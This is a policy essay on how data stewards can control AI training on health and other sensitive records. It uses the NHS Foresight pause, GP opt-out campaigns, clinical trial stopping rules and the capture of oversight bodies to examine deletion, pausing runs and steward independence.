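4. A router, the component that decides which experts handle each piece of text, starts to use the new expert.
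5. If the owner withdraws, the developer removes the expert and its entry in the router, with no further training.

Shi and colleagues built versions with up to 37 billion parameters and tested them on 31 tasks. Combining the public model with the owners' experts improved average performance by 41% relative to the public model alone. The largest version was small by frontier standards, and they simulated the owners, using seven datasets in place of private collections.

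The main attraction for a hospital network is that it can train the expert without its records leaving its computers. But the expert's weights do leave, and they may contain memorised passages from those records, so the hospitals would have to test the weights as they would any other trained model or train the expert with differential privacy. They would also need enough chips and skilled staff for the training.

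Withdrawing the hospital's expert fully removes what it learned only if the developer has kept it separate from the rest of the model. If the developer fine-tunes the combined model, or uses the model's answers to train a successor, some of what the expert learned may spread into weights that the hospital can't remove. The contract would have to forbid both. A frontier developer would probably dislike that restriction, since it improves its models by repeatedly training the whole system.

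### What still works after release

Whether a remedy can change a model that people are already using depends mostly on whether the developer has kept the weights private.

| Remedy | If the developer alone holds the weights | If anyone can download the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on future access | Leaves the model unchanged | Leaves the model unchanged |
| Damages or a fine | Punishes the developer but leaves the model unchanged | Punishes the developer but leaves the model unchanged |
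| Deletion order | Can work if it covers every copy and successor | Removes only the developer's copies |
| Unlearning | May stop the service from revealing the data, without proof of removal | Users can keep the old version or try to reverse the change |
| Removal of a FlexOlmo expert | Works if nothing else learned from that expert | Users can keep the version that includes it |

For a private model, only two of these remedies, deletion and the removal of an expert, could completely remove the data's influence, and both depend on the developer being honest about copies. The steward could ask for an inspection, as UK Biobank can with its researchers, but the developer could easily hide the files.

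Nothing in the table affects copies that other people have made of a public model. The steward can ask the websites that host the weights to take them down, much as Alibaba removed the Xianyu listings. That would make the model harder to find, and companies that care about their legal position might stop using it, but someone who wanted it for a harmful purpose would probably already have it.

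## Stopping a training run that has started

People may discover a problem only after training has begun, when the developer has spent money and may hold its own copy of the records. The clearest example of a steward stepping in at this stage came in June 2025, when NHS England paused a health model called Foresight after family doctors objected to the use of GP records.

### How Foresight got its data

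Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at King's College London and University College London first tried it on records from two NHS trusts. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the national version used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta.

For that version, the researchers used de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that these records covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or about 175 per person. The researchers wanted this much data because smaller datasets often miss rare diseases and minority groups, according to King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). The records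 and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment.

Some of the records came from a collection of coded GP histories that the NHS had started in 2020 for COVID-19 purposes only. The collection left out patients who had told their GP not to share their records. But ZME Science reported that this opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries, so patients could not keep their whole history out of the model.

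### Who approved the project

Foresight was one of more than 100 projects under an umbrella data agreement and had no agreement of its own. The NHS had made the umbrella agreement in 2020 with a group of universities studying COVID-19 and heart disease. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) led the programme through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre.

In *NHS*, health minister Merron (2025) told Parliament that independent advisers reviewed the umbrella agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022, and that a group representing GPs advised on it in 2020 and 2021. Individual projects, Merron said, needed approval only from the programme's own board. An NHS representative sat on the board and had to agree to each project before it could go ahead.

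NHS England therefore had a veto over Foresight and did not use it. However, the project began in 2023, after all of those reviews. The campaign group medConfidential searched the minutes of both advisory groups and found no discussion of Foresight (*Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, 2025). The advisers had approved a programme of COVID-19 research, and nobody went back to ask them whether it could include a generative model of the whole population's health.

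King's and UCL announced the project on May 7, 2025, with quotations from two cabinet ministers. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* quotes NHS England's national director of transformation, who praised it as "pioneering research". Eight days later, NHS England staff briefed the Advisory Group for Data, its current independent advisers. The staff described this use of data as novel and said they were still working on the governance of such projects, according to the minutes (NHS England, 2025).

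### The GPs' objection

The Joint GP IT Committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* dates the letter to the month before the pause. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

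David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known anyone was using the COVID-19 data to train an AI model, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. RCGP (2025) based its objection on GPs' position as data controllers, the people legally responsible for their patients' records. The committee could not order a pause, but NHS England needed GPs' cooperation for its other data projects and agreed to stop while its own data protection officer investigated.

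NHS England paused the project but defended it. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England said that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the agreement, only approved researchers could enter the secure environment, and staff checked results before the results left it. These points don't contradict the GPs' complaint, because the advisory group had reviewed the agreement but not the model.

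NHS England also stopped the programme from starting new projects without outside advice. According to the June 5 minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), NHS England would send the last eight projects awaiting approval to the group. A week later, in a review that Foresight had never undergone, the group supported four and declined to support the other four, mostly because COVID-19 was not central enough to them. The June 12 minutes, also in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), contradict medConfidential's claim that the group turned down a majority.

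The objection came from outside the access process, after training had begun. The board, its NHS member and the programme's quarterly reports to the NHS had not led anyone to stop the project, and the platform's security had not failed. GP leaders probably learned of Foresight from the publicity. If the researchers had waited to announce the project until they had results to publish, the objection might have come a year later. UK Biobank also learned from an outsider that people were selling its data.

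### What the regulator did

In July 2025 medConfidential sent the ICO an 11-page complaint, arguing that the project broke the promise to use the GP data only for COVID-19, that HDR UK had made decisions that belonged to NHS England, and that removing names had not made the records anonymous. For example, the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her linked history.

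Little of what followed is public. NHS England updated its advisers in a confidential session in August (NHS England, 2025). When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

The main account of the ICO's findings comes from a critic, medConfidential. Its *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's rules. It also reports that the ICO found NHS England, not HDR UK, legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. medConfidential disputes the last two conclusions and says the ICO relied on what HDR UK had told NHS England. NHS England had paused the project before the ICO reached any finding.

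### The researchers' defence and its critics

The researchers can fairly say they followed the process the NHS gave them. Their project went through a board with an NHS representative, and members of the public helped review it. The data never left the platform. King's announcement said the model was restricted to COVID-related research, although the researchers hoped to widen its scope. If the board should have sent the project to independent advisers, much of the blame belongs to NHS England, which helped design the process and had a veto within it.

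medConfidential replies that HDR UK was much more than an applicant, because its own data science centre ran the approvals. It also doubts that the COVID-19 restriction meant much, since the announcement promoted the model as a way to predict heart attacks and new diagnoses in general. There is some force in this. The pandemic affected almost every kind of illness, so a research team could connect nearly any prediction to COVID-19 if nobody independent had to agree.

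On technical grounds, the group criticises the researchers for having no plan to show that the model did not contain personal data. In experiments by Stibbe and colleagues, small models trained on coded records memorised very little, but Foresight's training data covered about 250 times as many patients, and nobody has published a similar test of it. medConfidential concedes that the team could have carried out the project safely within the agreed rules. Neither side has produced evidence that the model harmed a patient, and they disagree mainly about who had the right to decide.

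### What the pause achieved

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper that other scientists had not yet reviewed. According to a passage medConfidential quotes from it, the team had already trained several versions of the model, including on the full training dataset, when NHS England cut off access. The team had also generated predictions about COVID-19 outcomes and begun to measure their accuracy, but had not asked to export any results.

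The pause therefore came too late to prevent the training, but it stopped the researchers from finishing their evaluation, taking results out or using the model. NHS England could enforce the pause without a court because it controlled the platform that held both the data and the weights. In July 2025, medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder on that platform.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks how the 2025 announcement could make claims about the model's success if no checked results had left the platform. Most of the announcement described what the model "could" do, which needed no results. NHS England's case study went further by saying that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and it's hard to see what evidence supported that.

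Foresight was still paused after the preprint appeared. medConfidential says that HDR UK never submitted it to the Advisory Group for Data, and that HDR UK applied to move the work to a secure environment in Wales. The preprint calls for transparent governance, continuing engagement with the public and professionals, and testing in real clinical settings.

The same objection might be weaker next time. According to medConfidential, a 2026 government direction allowed wider use of the pandemic GP data, which would remove the "COVID only" argument for later projects. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) describes a government proposal to shift control over patient records from clinicians to politicians, which could also leave GPs without standing to object.

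### Mass opt-outs

Public opposition had already halted two larger plans for English GP records. The first, care.data, would have regularly copied coded records from every practice into a national database and linked them to hospital data. In January 2014, NHS England sent households leaflets, which had no opt-out form and which many people did not remember receiving. Doctors and privacy campaigners objected, partly because companies might get access. NHS England postponed the plan that February and abandoned it in July 2016.

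By then about 1.2 million people, roughly 2% of patients, had opted out of having the central NHS data body share their records. That body had admitted in 2015 that it was not yet acting on about 700,000 of these opt-outs. A refusal could therefore add to the political pressure without stopping the person's records from being shared.

The second plan, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, repeated many of the same mistakes. NHS Digital announced it in May 2021 and meant to start collecting records on July 1, so patients had only a few weeks to hear about it and object. Nearly 1.3 million people registered a national opt-out in June alone, up from about 107,000 in May. Total opt-outs reached about 3 million, or 5% of patients. After protests from doctors and the threat of a lawsuit, ministers delayed the start until September and then, on July 19, postponed it indefinitely.

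The government said it would not restart the upload until it had met several conditions, including clearing the backlog of opt-outs, providing a secure environment for the data and being able to delete the records of patients who opted out after their data had been uploaded. NHS Digital could delete records from a database, but there is no equally simple way to remove their influence from a trained model.

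Both campaigns worked because each opt-out was a visible sign of distrust in a public service, and because ministers had to answer for it. The data would still have been useful, since a collection that lost 5% of patients would have covered more than 50 million people.

Both plans also ended before the national collection began. The COVID-19 collection was already running and continued after the 2021 plan collapsed. medConfidential describes this collection as a hurried version of that plan. Campaigners kept GP histories out of one national database, but the NHS was gathering similar histories in another, which the Foresight team started to use two years later.

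### How trial monitoring committees decide to stop

Medical research has a more orderly way of halting work in progress. A large clinical trial usually has a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the company or agency running the trial. Committee members can see which patients received which treatment, whereas the researchers normally can't. They review the results at set points during the trial and each time recommend continuing, changing or stopping it.

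Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a drug has no effect and the committee would stop the trial if the difference between the groups were large enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time. One check gives a 5% risk of a false alarm, but five checks raise it to about 14%. Committees therefore agree on stricter limits, called stopping boundaries, before the trial starts.

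The O'Brien-Fleming method makes the boundary very strict at first and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. With five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm risk of 5%, the boundary at look *k* is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

Here z measures how far the result is from what chance alone would normally produce. For example, a trial with two equal groups might end after 500 deaths, with a look at the data after every 100. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to be in either group, and z is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total number of deaths.

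| Look | Total deaths | Boundary (z) | Chance of so large a gap if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that crosses the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 73 to 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 123 to 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 173 to 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 223 to 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 273 to 227 |

In this example, the committee needs the same gap of 46 deaths every time, which is extraordinary among 100 deaths but only moderately surprising among 500. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because continuing to give patients a dangerous drug is worse than giving up early on a useful one.

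The committee normally only advises, and the trial's sponsor decides whether to stop. But sponsors have strong reasons to follow the advice, since ethics committees and drug regulators would want to know why they had ignored it. In December 2006 a committee found 82 deaths among patients taking Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial almost immediately and abandoned the drug.

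Committees have also overturned accepted medical practice. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors to prevent dangerous heart rhythms. A trial stopped testing both drugs in 1989 because more patients were dying on the drugs than on a placebo. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

The record also includes a serious failure. In late 1999, the committee for a trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw that 79 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on an older drug. The trial was designed mainly to study stomach damage, and the committee let it continue. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the risk to the heart. Boundaries agreed in advance give a committee little help with a harm that nobody planned to measure.

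### Halting a frontier run

Pausing a frontier run is technically easy, because the developer can resume from its last checkpoint. But a steward can't simply close an account, as NHS England did with Foresight, because the developer owns the chips and probably has a copy of the data.

A pause like Foresight's would need a clause in the access agreement requiring the developer to stop using every copy of the records within, say, 24 hours of notice from the steward. If the developer refused, the steward could ask a court for a temporary order. English courts normally require the claimant to promise to cover the other side's losses if the claim later fails. If an idle computing cluster cost $2 million a day, a 60-day halt would put $120 million at risk, which few health charities could afford. The agreement could cap that liability, or a data protection authority could act instead if personal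 data were involved.

The effect of an objection would also depend on when the developer used the records. If a developer added them on day 80 of a 90-day run and the steward objected on day 85, the developer could return to the checkpoint from the end of day 79 and lose six days of work. If it had mixed the records in from the first day, it would have to discard all 85 days. A steward should therefore insist that the developer use its data in a separate, late stage and keep the checkpoint from just before. Returning to that checkpoint would remove the records' influence far more reliably than unlearning, but the developer could then continue training without them.

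Outsiders can object only if they know about the run. Foresight's critics had an announcement to react to, but frontier developers often say little about a model until they are ready to release it. A public register of approved uses would help, provided the steward listed each model separately before training began.

Mass opt-outs would be harder to use against a frontier developer. The 2021 campaign took about ten weeks to win an indefinite delay, and a frontier run might finish in that time. People would need to know about the run when it started, and their opt-outs would have to bind everyone who already held copies of their records. Even then, the developer could probably manage without 5% of the records. Effective pressure would have to come from a government willing to intervene, because no minister answers to Parliament for a private company.

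A monitoring committee fits the problem better because it would start work before the run and could examine the model in time to recommend changes. It might test a checkpoint after each fifth of the planned computation. The developer would have to give the committee direct access to those checkpoints, and both would need to agree beforehand which capabilities to test and what results would trigger a pause.

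The O'Brien-Fleming boundary would be a poor choice because it is designed to avoid stopping early on weak evidence. For a dangerous capability, the committee would probably accept more false alarms. Suppose the parties consider a model unsafe if it can solve 60% of a certain kind of laboratory problem, and each look uses 200 new problems. A model at the limit would usually score within about seven points of 60%. If the committee paused training at any score of 53% or higher, it would miss such a model only about 2% of the time. It would also pause a model with a true ability of 50% about one time in five, and the developer would have to pay for the delay.

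A training run also has no comparison group, and a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities can reflect a poor test as easily as a safe model. The Vioxx case is a warning, because a committee that tested only for biological risks might not notice the model's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. The committee would need to be free to add tests during the run and to recommend a pause for reasons not specified in advance.

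A health steward could require such a committee as a condition of access, but only for the stage of training that used the steward's records. The committee would have authority over the rest of the run only if the developer consented or a new law required it. A drug company that ignores its monitoring committee risks losing a regulator's approval for the drug, but a frontier developer in December 2026 needs no such approval to continue training. The committee's recommendation to pause would therefore have to be binding, at least until an outside regulator had reviewed it.

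## Keeping the steward independent

A developer has a strong reason to influence a committee that can pause a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A steward is captured when it serves the organisations it is meant to check, or those that fund or appoint it. This can happen without bribery, and the steward's members may sincerely believe they are still independent.

| Route to capture | How it could affect decisions | Best-documented case |
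| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding by applicants | A refusal may cost the steward a customer | Commercial ethics boards in the United States |
| Appointment by the body being checked | The company can choose agreeable reviewers or dispense with them | DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel |
| Government pressure | Officials who want a project to go ahead treat scrutiny as delay | NHS England's Advisory Group for Data |
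| Abolition | A reorganisation removes the steward or its powers | NHS Digital's advisory group on data release |
| A mission to promote data use | Refusals count against the steward's own goals | UK Biobank's efforts to attract researchers |
| Shared professional outlook | Reviewers see a problem mainly as their colleagues see it | UK Biobank's review of its own data breach |

A conflict of interest is a reason to worry about a steward's decisions, but it isn't evidence that they are bad. Showing that they are bad would require comparing them with those of a similar body without the conflict, or finding particular decisions that a careful reviewer would not have made. Critics have documented many conflicts, but hardly anyone has made such a comparison.

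### Ethics boards that charge the companies they review

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally regulated research on people before it begins. Universities and hospitals traditionally ran these boards for their own researchers. Independent boards belong to no research institution, and many are businesses that earn money from reviews.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this market in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Independent boards' share of research on experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of the increase by disrupting work at universities. Two companies with private equity backing, WCG and Advarra, reviewed 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or about 44% of all this research.

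The conflict of interest arises because a drug company that dislikes a board's decisions can take its next trial elsewhere. Several experts told GAO that for-profit boards might approve studies quickly to please a client. Independent boards were faster in GAO's small sample, where two of them took about three weeks to reach final approval and two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks.

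The speed of independent boards is poor evidence that they are lax. They often meet several times a week and pay their members, whereas university boards rely on volunteers and sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as check its ethics. University boards have a conflict of interest too, because their universities earn money from research grants.

Inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide some evidence about the quality of review boards. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections between 2010 and 2021 and reached its most serious finding in 4% of them, and in 7% of those at independent boards. The difference may mean little, because if independent boards accounted for 5% of the inspections, 7% would be about six cases. The most common faults in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence of whether a board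 approved dangerous research.

Inspections are also infrequent. Each year, the FDA inspected about 13% of the organisations that ran boards. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded health research, inspected fewer than 1%, and did not complete a routine inspection of an independent board until 2022. According to GAO's updates on its recommendations, the FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The FDA now plans to visit each independent board at least once every five years.

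GAO came closest to catching a bad decision in 2009, when it made up a medical device and sent a study of it to three independent boards. The one board that approved the study agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. The test proved that a commercial board could fail badly, but it included no university boards, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) presented GAO's later report as evidence that private equity had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO was more cautious, finding no validated measure of how well a board protects people. Some experts said there was no evidence that the usual precautions against conflicts lead to more ethical decisions. GAO recommended that the government look for better measures. Officials consulted experts at several meetings but adopted no new measure,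 and GAO still closed the recommendation.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind's reviewers

In 2015 the Royal Free began working with Google's DeepMind on Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to sudden kidney damage. At the time, Streams displayed warnings from a standard NHS formula and did not use AI.

In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by giving patients' details to DeepMind to test the app before it was fully in use. The hospital was legally responsible because DeepMind was processing the data on the hospital's behalf. DeepMind admitted that it had focused on what clinicians wanted and neglected its accountability to patients: "We got that wrong and we need to do better." DeepMind Health (2017) also admitted that its first agreement with the hospital could have been much more detailed.

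DeepMind set up its health division in 2016 with a panel of nine unpaid outside reviewers. They signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire their own lawyers and security testers at DeepMind's expense. The company required only that they publish an annual report. In the second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) credited the company with publishing its contracts and greatly improving its work with patients. It also criticised a "very notable gap" in what the company told the public about its relationship with Google.

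However, the panel's independence had limits. Under terms it had agreed to by June 2018, reviewers would receive £6,157 a year and serve one-year appointments, normally for up to three years. They would give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The panel's chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision.

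That month, King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said that the panel focused too much on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

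In 2017 the reviewers wrote that, as far as they could tell, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google. TechCrunch recalled this statement after the announcement. The panel ended just as DeepMind Health's relationship with Google, which it had questioned for two years, was about to become much closer.

Nothing suggests that the reviewers softened their findings to keep their positions, and both their reports contained criticism. But DeepMind did not need to influence them, because it could close the panel. It had no such power over the ICO, which said it expected the measures from its audits to remain in place.

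### The NHS's data-release advisers

Until February 2023, the custodian of England's national health data was NHS Digital, a separate body from NHS England, which runs the health service. NHS Digital's Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) reviewed requests for the data, including those from NHS England.

IGARD was the product of several reorganisations. The NHS had disbanded an advisory group on GP data in 2015 and divided its work between two other bodies, according to Digital Health's *Data advisory group to disband* (2015). IGARD's creation later strengthened oversight. UKAuthority's *IGARD takes over from DAAG with a brief to improve accountability* reports that IGARD's predecessor had advised only on hospital and mental health data, whereas IGARD would scrutinise everything NHS Digital released.

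A 2021 review recommended merging NHS Digital into NHS England to speed up the health service's digital plans. The government promised that the merger would "streamline data sharing processes" and keep rigorous safeguards (Department of Health and Social Care's *Major reforms to NHS tech agenda accelerated* (2022)). However, NHS England would now decide on its own requests for data. Nicola Byrne, who advises the government on patient confidentiality as the National Data Guardian, saw "an inherent tension" in this (Health Business' *Data protection concerns over NHS Digital merger*).

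The Advisory Group for Data replaced IGARD, under rules in the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England’s protection of patient data* (2023).

| | IGARD | Advisory Group for Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | All independent | An independent chair and majority, plus NHS England staff |
| Whom it advises | NHS Digital, the data's custodian | NHS England, which both holds and uses the data |
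| Requests it reviews | All data that NHS Digital released | Mainly complex, novel or contentious requests |
| Power | Advice only | Advice only |

The group must publish minutes, except on sensitive matters, and record a member's dissent if the member asks. NHS England's board or one of its sub-committees approves the group's terms of reference. The National Data Guardian (2024) thought having staff in the room would help the group get quick answers, but warned of an "uncomfortable shift in power dynamics". Byrne also urged ministers to put a duty in the regulations to publish guidance on independent oversight, so that it would not depend on who was health secretary.

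The new group soon came under pressure. In July 2023 a committee of NHS England concluded that someone should audit the group to ensure that its decisions "are proportionate and are not unnecessarily disruptive to delivery and transformation", according to a question to ministers that Parallel Parliament reproduces. It is reasonable to ask whether a committee causes needless delay, but here the organisation under scrutiny was judging how much scrutiny was too much. The group had no agreed terms of reference to point to, and still had none in March 2024, more than a year after the merger, according to minutes from NHS England (2024).

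It's hard to say whether the advice got worse. The new group still declined to support some projects, and the umbrella agreement that let Foresight bypass it dated from IGARD's time. Nobody appears to have compared how the two groups treated similar requests.

The arrangements are about to change again. Jon Fistein became the group's chair in 2026, and three new independent members joined through open recruitment. In *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data*, Fistein expects NHS England's responsibilities for data to move to the health department. That would bring the group closer to ministers. Political pressure can work against access as well as for it. The government asked UK Biobank to close its platform in April 2026.

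### UK Biobank as promoter and police

UK Biobank exists so that researchers can use its data, and its participants volunteered for that purpose. It therefore has good reasons to attract users, but it also has to decide which of them to refuse or punish.

UK Biobank's board includes representatives of its main funders, such as Wellcome and the Medical Research Council. In 2019 senior figures from both attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data, according to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee. When the charity moved most work onto its own platform in 2024, imaging researchers abroad objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank created exemptions. These may have been sensible, but medConfidential complains in *Annex 4* that the charity has not disclosed which projects received them, so outsiders can't judge.

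In an earlier dispute, the Observer reported in November 2023 that UK Biobank had supplied data to companies in the insurance sector, although it had told volunteers that insurers would not get any individual's information. The charity replied that the promise covered identifiable information and that approved companies had received only de-identified data for health research. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank later changed its policy on insurers but told participants only in a newsletter. The change suggests that the committee had misjudged what participants would accept, and that publicity corrected a mistake that internal review had missed. It doesn't prove that the earlier approvals broke the rules.

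The claims about "race science" are harder to assess. In October 2024 The Guardian reported, based partly on undercover filming, that a far-right network had claimed to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people named and had blocked one of them, Emil Kirkegaard, because it did not consider him a genuine researcher. Its analysts thought the group was probably discussing summary statistics that anyone can download, partly because the transcript mentioned a type of file that UK Biobank does not use.

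That is a plausible explanation, and UK Biobank had no obvious wish to help these people. But UK Biobank's evidence has gaps. An unapproved person can use an approved colleague's account, as happened before the 2026 sale listings. The charity also relied on an internet search that found nothing, and its paid monitoring later missed those listings. The Guardian refused to give UK Biobank the full transcript and video. An independent investigator with access to the recording and the charity's records might have settled the matter.

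UK Biobank investigated the 2026 breach through a five-person Oversight Committee, whose members all already served on the charity's board or committees. Its chair, Bernard Taylor, also led the charity's audit and information governance committees. Another member, Michael Ferguson, chairs the Access Committee. The secretary was UK Biobank's General Counsel, who had taken part in the response to the listings.

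UK Biobank points out that two of the five were external members of its information governance committee, that an independent security expert took part and that participants gave evidence. It also accepted all nine recommendations. The committee did admit that the charity had been too slow to police researchers. But one recommendation was to review the access procedures with "such external assistance as may be required". The chair of the Access Committee therefore helped decide how much outside scrutiny access decisions would get.

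medConfidential compares the report unfavourably with Nick Partridge's 2014 review of NHS data releases, which it says led to meaningful changes. Yet Partridge was a non-executive director of the organisation that then held the data. An insider can evidently conduct a searching review, although outsiders have more reason to trust one when the investigators have no decisions of their own to defend.

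### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best evidence about payment comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to test a different system at randomly selected factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

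The experiment is evidence that an auditor's incentives can change its decisions, which GAO could not establish for ethics boards. But it changed several things at once, so the central fund may not explain the whole effect. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an application, because a second engineer can check the measurement. Still, the experiment supports paying a steward through a compulsory levy instead of a fee from each applicant, and having someone else recheck a sample of its decisions.

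The other safeguards have weaker support:

- Fixed terms: a member who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the people who make appointments. DeepMind's one-year terms offered little of this protection because the company controlled renewals. Nobody has shown that longer terms improve decisions, and frequent turnover loses experience, which is why Byrne wanted some of IGARD's members to stay on.
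- Participant seats: American review boards must have at least one member from outside the institution, but that person need not attend for a vote to count. A single participant on a board of nine would also lose most disputes. Participants may notice problems that researchers overlook, but there is no good evidence on how often they change the outcome.
- Published reasons: published minutes exposed the gap in the scrutiny of Foresight, but too late to prevent the training.
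- Outside appeal: this would protect users from a steward that judges its own disputes, as GISAID does. It would guard against leniency only if patients could challenge approvals too.

Disclosure rules seem to help somewhat. GAO cites a 2015 survey of university review board members in which 20% of those with conflicts admitted they did not always disclose them, down from 45% in a 2005 study. But 25% had voted on a study in which they had a conflict, which federal rules forbid. The survey did not establish whether their votes changed any decisions.

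An outside body with its own legal powers can also correct a steward without appointing the steward's members. After a request from the National Data Guardian, NHS England admitted that an official assessment had wrongly described suppliers' access to patient data. It corrected the document, apologised and began reviewing suppliers' permissions. The guardian could press NHS England on this because the post exists under an Act of Parliament and does not depend on NHS England's approval.

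### What a frontier developer's money changes

A commercial ethics board has many clients and can usually afford to lose one, but a steward for frontier training might have only five or six applicants, each far richer than the steward. If the steward receives £10 million a year from other sources and a developer pays another £5 million for access, refusing that developer's next model could cost the steward a third of its income. For a developer with £10 billion in annual revenue, the payment would be 0.05% of that.

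A levy would reduce this problem only if developers had to pay it whatever the steward decided. If five developers each paid £3 million a year by law, even when they made no applications, a refusal would cost the steward nothing. If the steward instead earned a royalty on approved models, it would lose income whenever it refused one. The law should also fix the levy for several years, because developers could otherwise lobby to cut it after an unwelcome decision.

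Financial support can take less obvious forms. UK Biobank's cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, donates data storage credits that help the charity keep its platform affordable. Its parent company, Amazon, is also a major investor in Anthropic. There's no evidence that this has affected any access decision, but a steward that depended on a developer's backer for computing would find it awkward to refuse that developer. A steward should buy the service at a published price or be able to switch to another supplier.

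Expert reviewers' independence is also at risk, because they could often earn several times as much by building frontier models as by judging them. A reviewer who hopes for such a job may hesitate to antagonize developers. Some ethics boards forbid members to own shares in the company that runs the board, and keep members separate from its sales staff. A frontier steward could ban its members from holding developers' shares and require them to wait before joining a developer. These rules would make it harder to recruit experts, so the steward would have to pay them well.

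Rights of appeal also favour rich applicants. If each appeal cost the steward £500,000, ten appeals in a year would use half of a £10 million budget, and the steward's staff might start approving borderline requests to avoid the expense. The appeal body could limit this pressure by making developers pay both sides' costs when they lose.

No rule about members or fees protects a steward from abolition. An Act of Parliament created NHS Digital, but ministers abolished it through regulations. A frontier developer could argue that a strict steward was driving investment abroad. The law that sets up a steward could at least keep the steward's refusals and conditions in force after it closes, until an equally independent body has reviewed them. A developer would then gain much less from having the steward abolished.

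## Handling frontier-scale data and caseloads

A levy on developers would have to pay for the checking as well as the steward's independence. The amount of checking depends on who applies. When UK Biobank closed its platform in April 2026, it had to email 28,582 researchers, most of them working on projects tiny by an AI company's standards. A frontier steward might have five or six applicants and review 20 training runs a year. But one run can draw on dozens of collections with different owners in different countries, and the developer will want to reuse the data each time it retrains the model.

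### The cost of checking by hand

UK Biobank estimated that checking outputs manually would need more than 80 full-time staff. It did not publish a cost, but job advertisements allow a rough estimate. UK Biobank's *Assistant Data Analyst (Airlock)* (2026) offered £35,559 a year for reviewing outputs, and a later version, *Assistant data analyst (airlock)* (2026), offered £30,599. Queen Mary University of London's *Trusted Research Environment Officer* (2025) offered up to £51,040 for a comparable post. The last column adds an assumed 30% for pensions, employer's taxes and similar costs.

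| Salary assumed | 80 salaries | Total yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £30,599 | £2.4 million | £3.2 million |
| £35,559 | £2.8 million | £3.7 million |
| £51,040 | £4.1 million | £5.3 million |

The middle figure works out at about £900 a year for each of UK Biobank's 4,000 or so projects. That seems affordable, but UK Biobank still wanted to automate the work. *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), its notice to potential suppliers, describes manual checks as costly, fallible and unable to keep up. UK Biobank's users published 5,000 papers in one year, and tighter vetting of researchers and institutions, which Caixin reported in November, will add to the workload.

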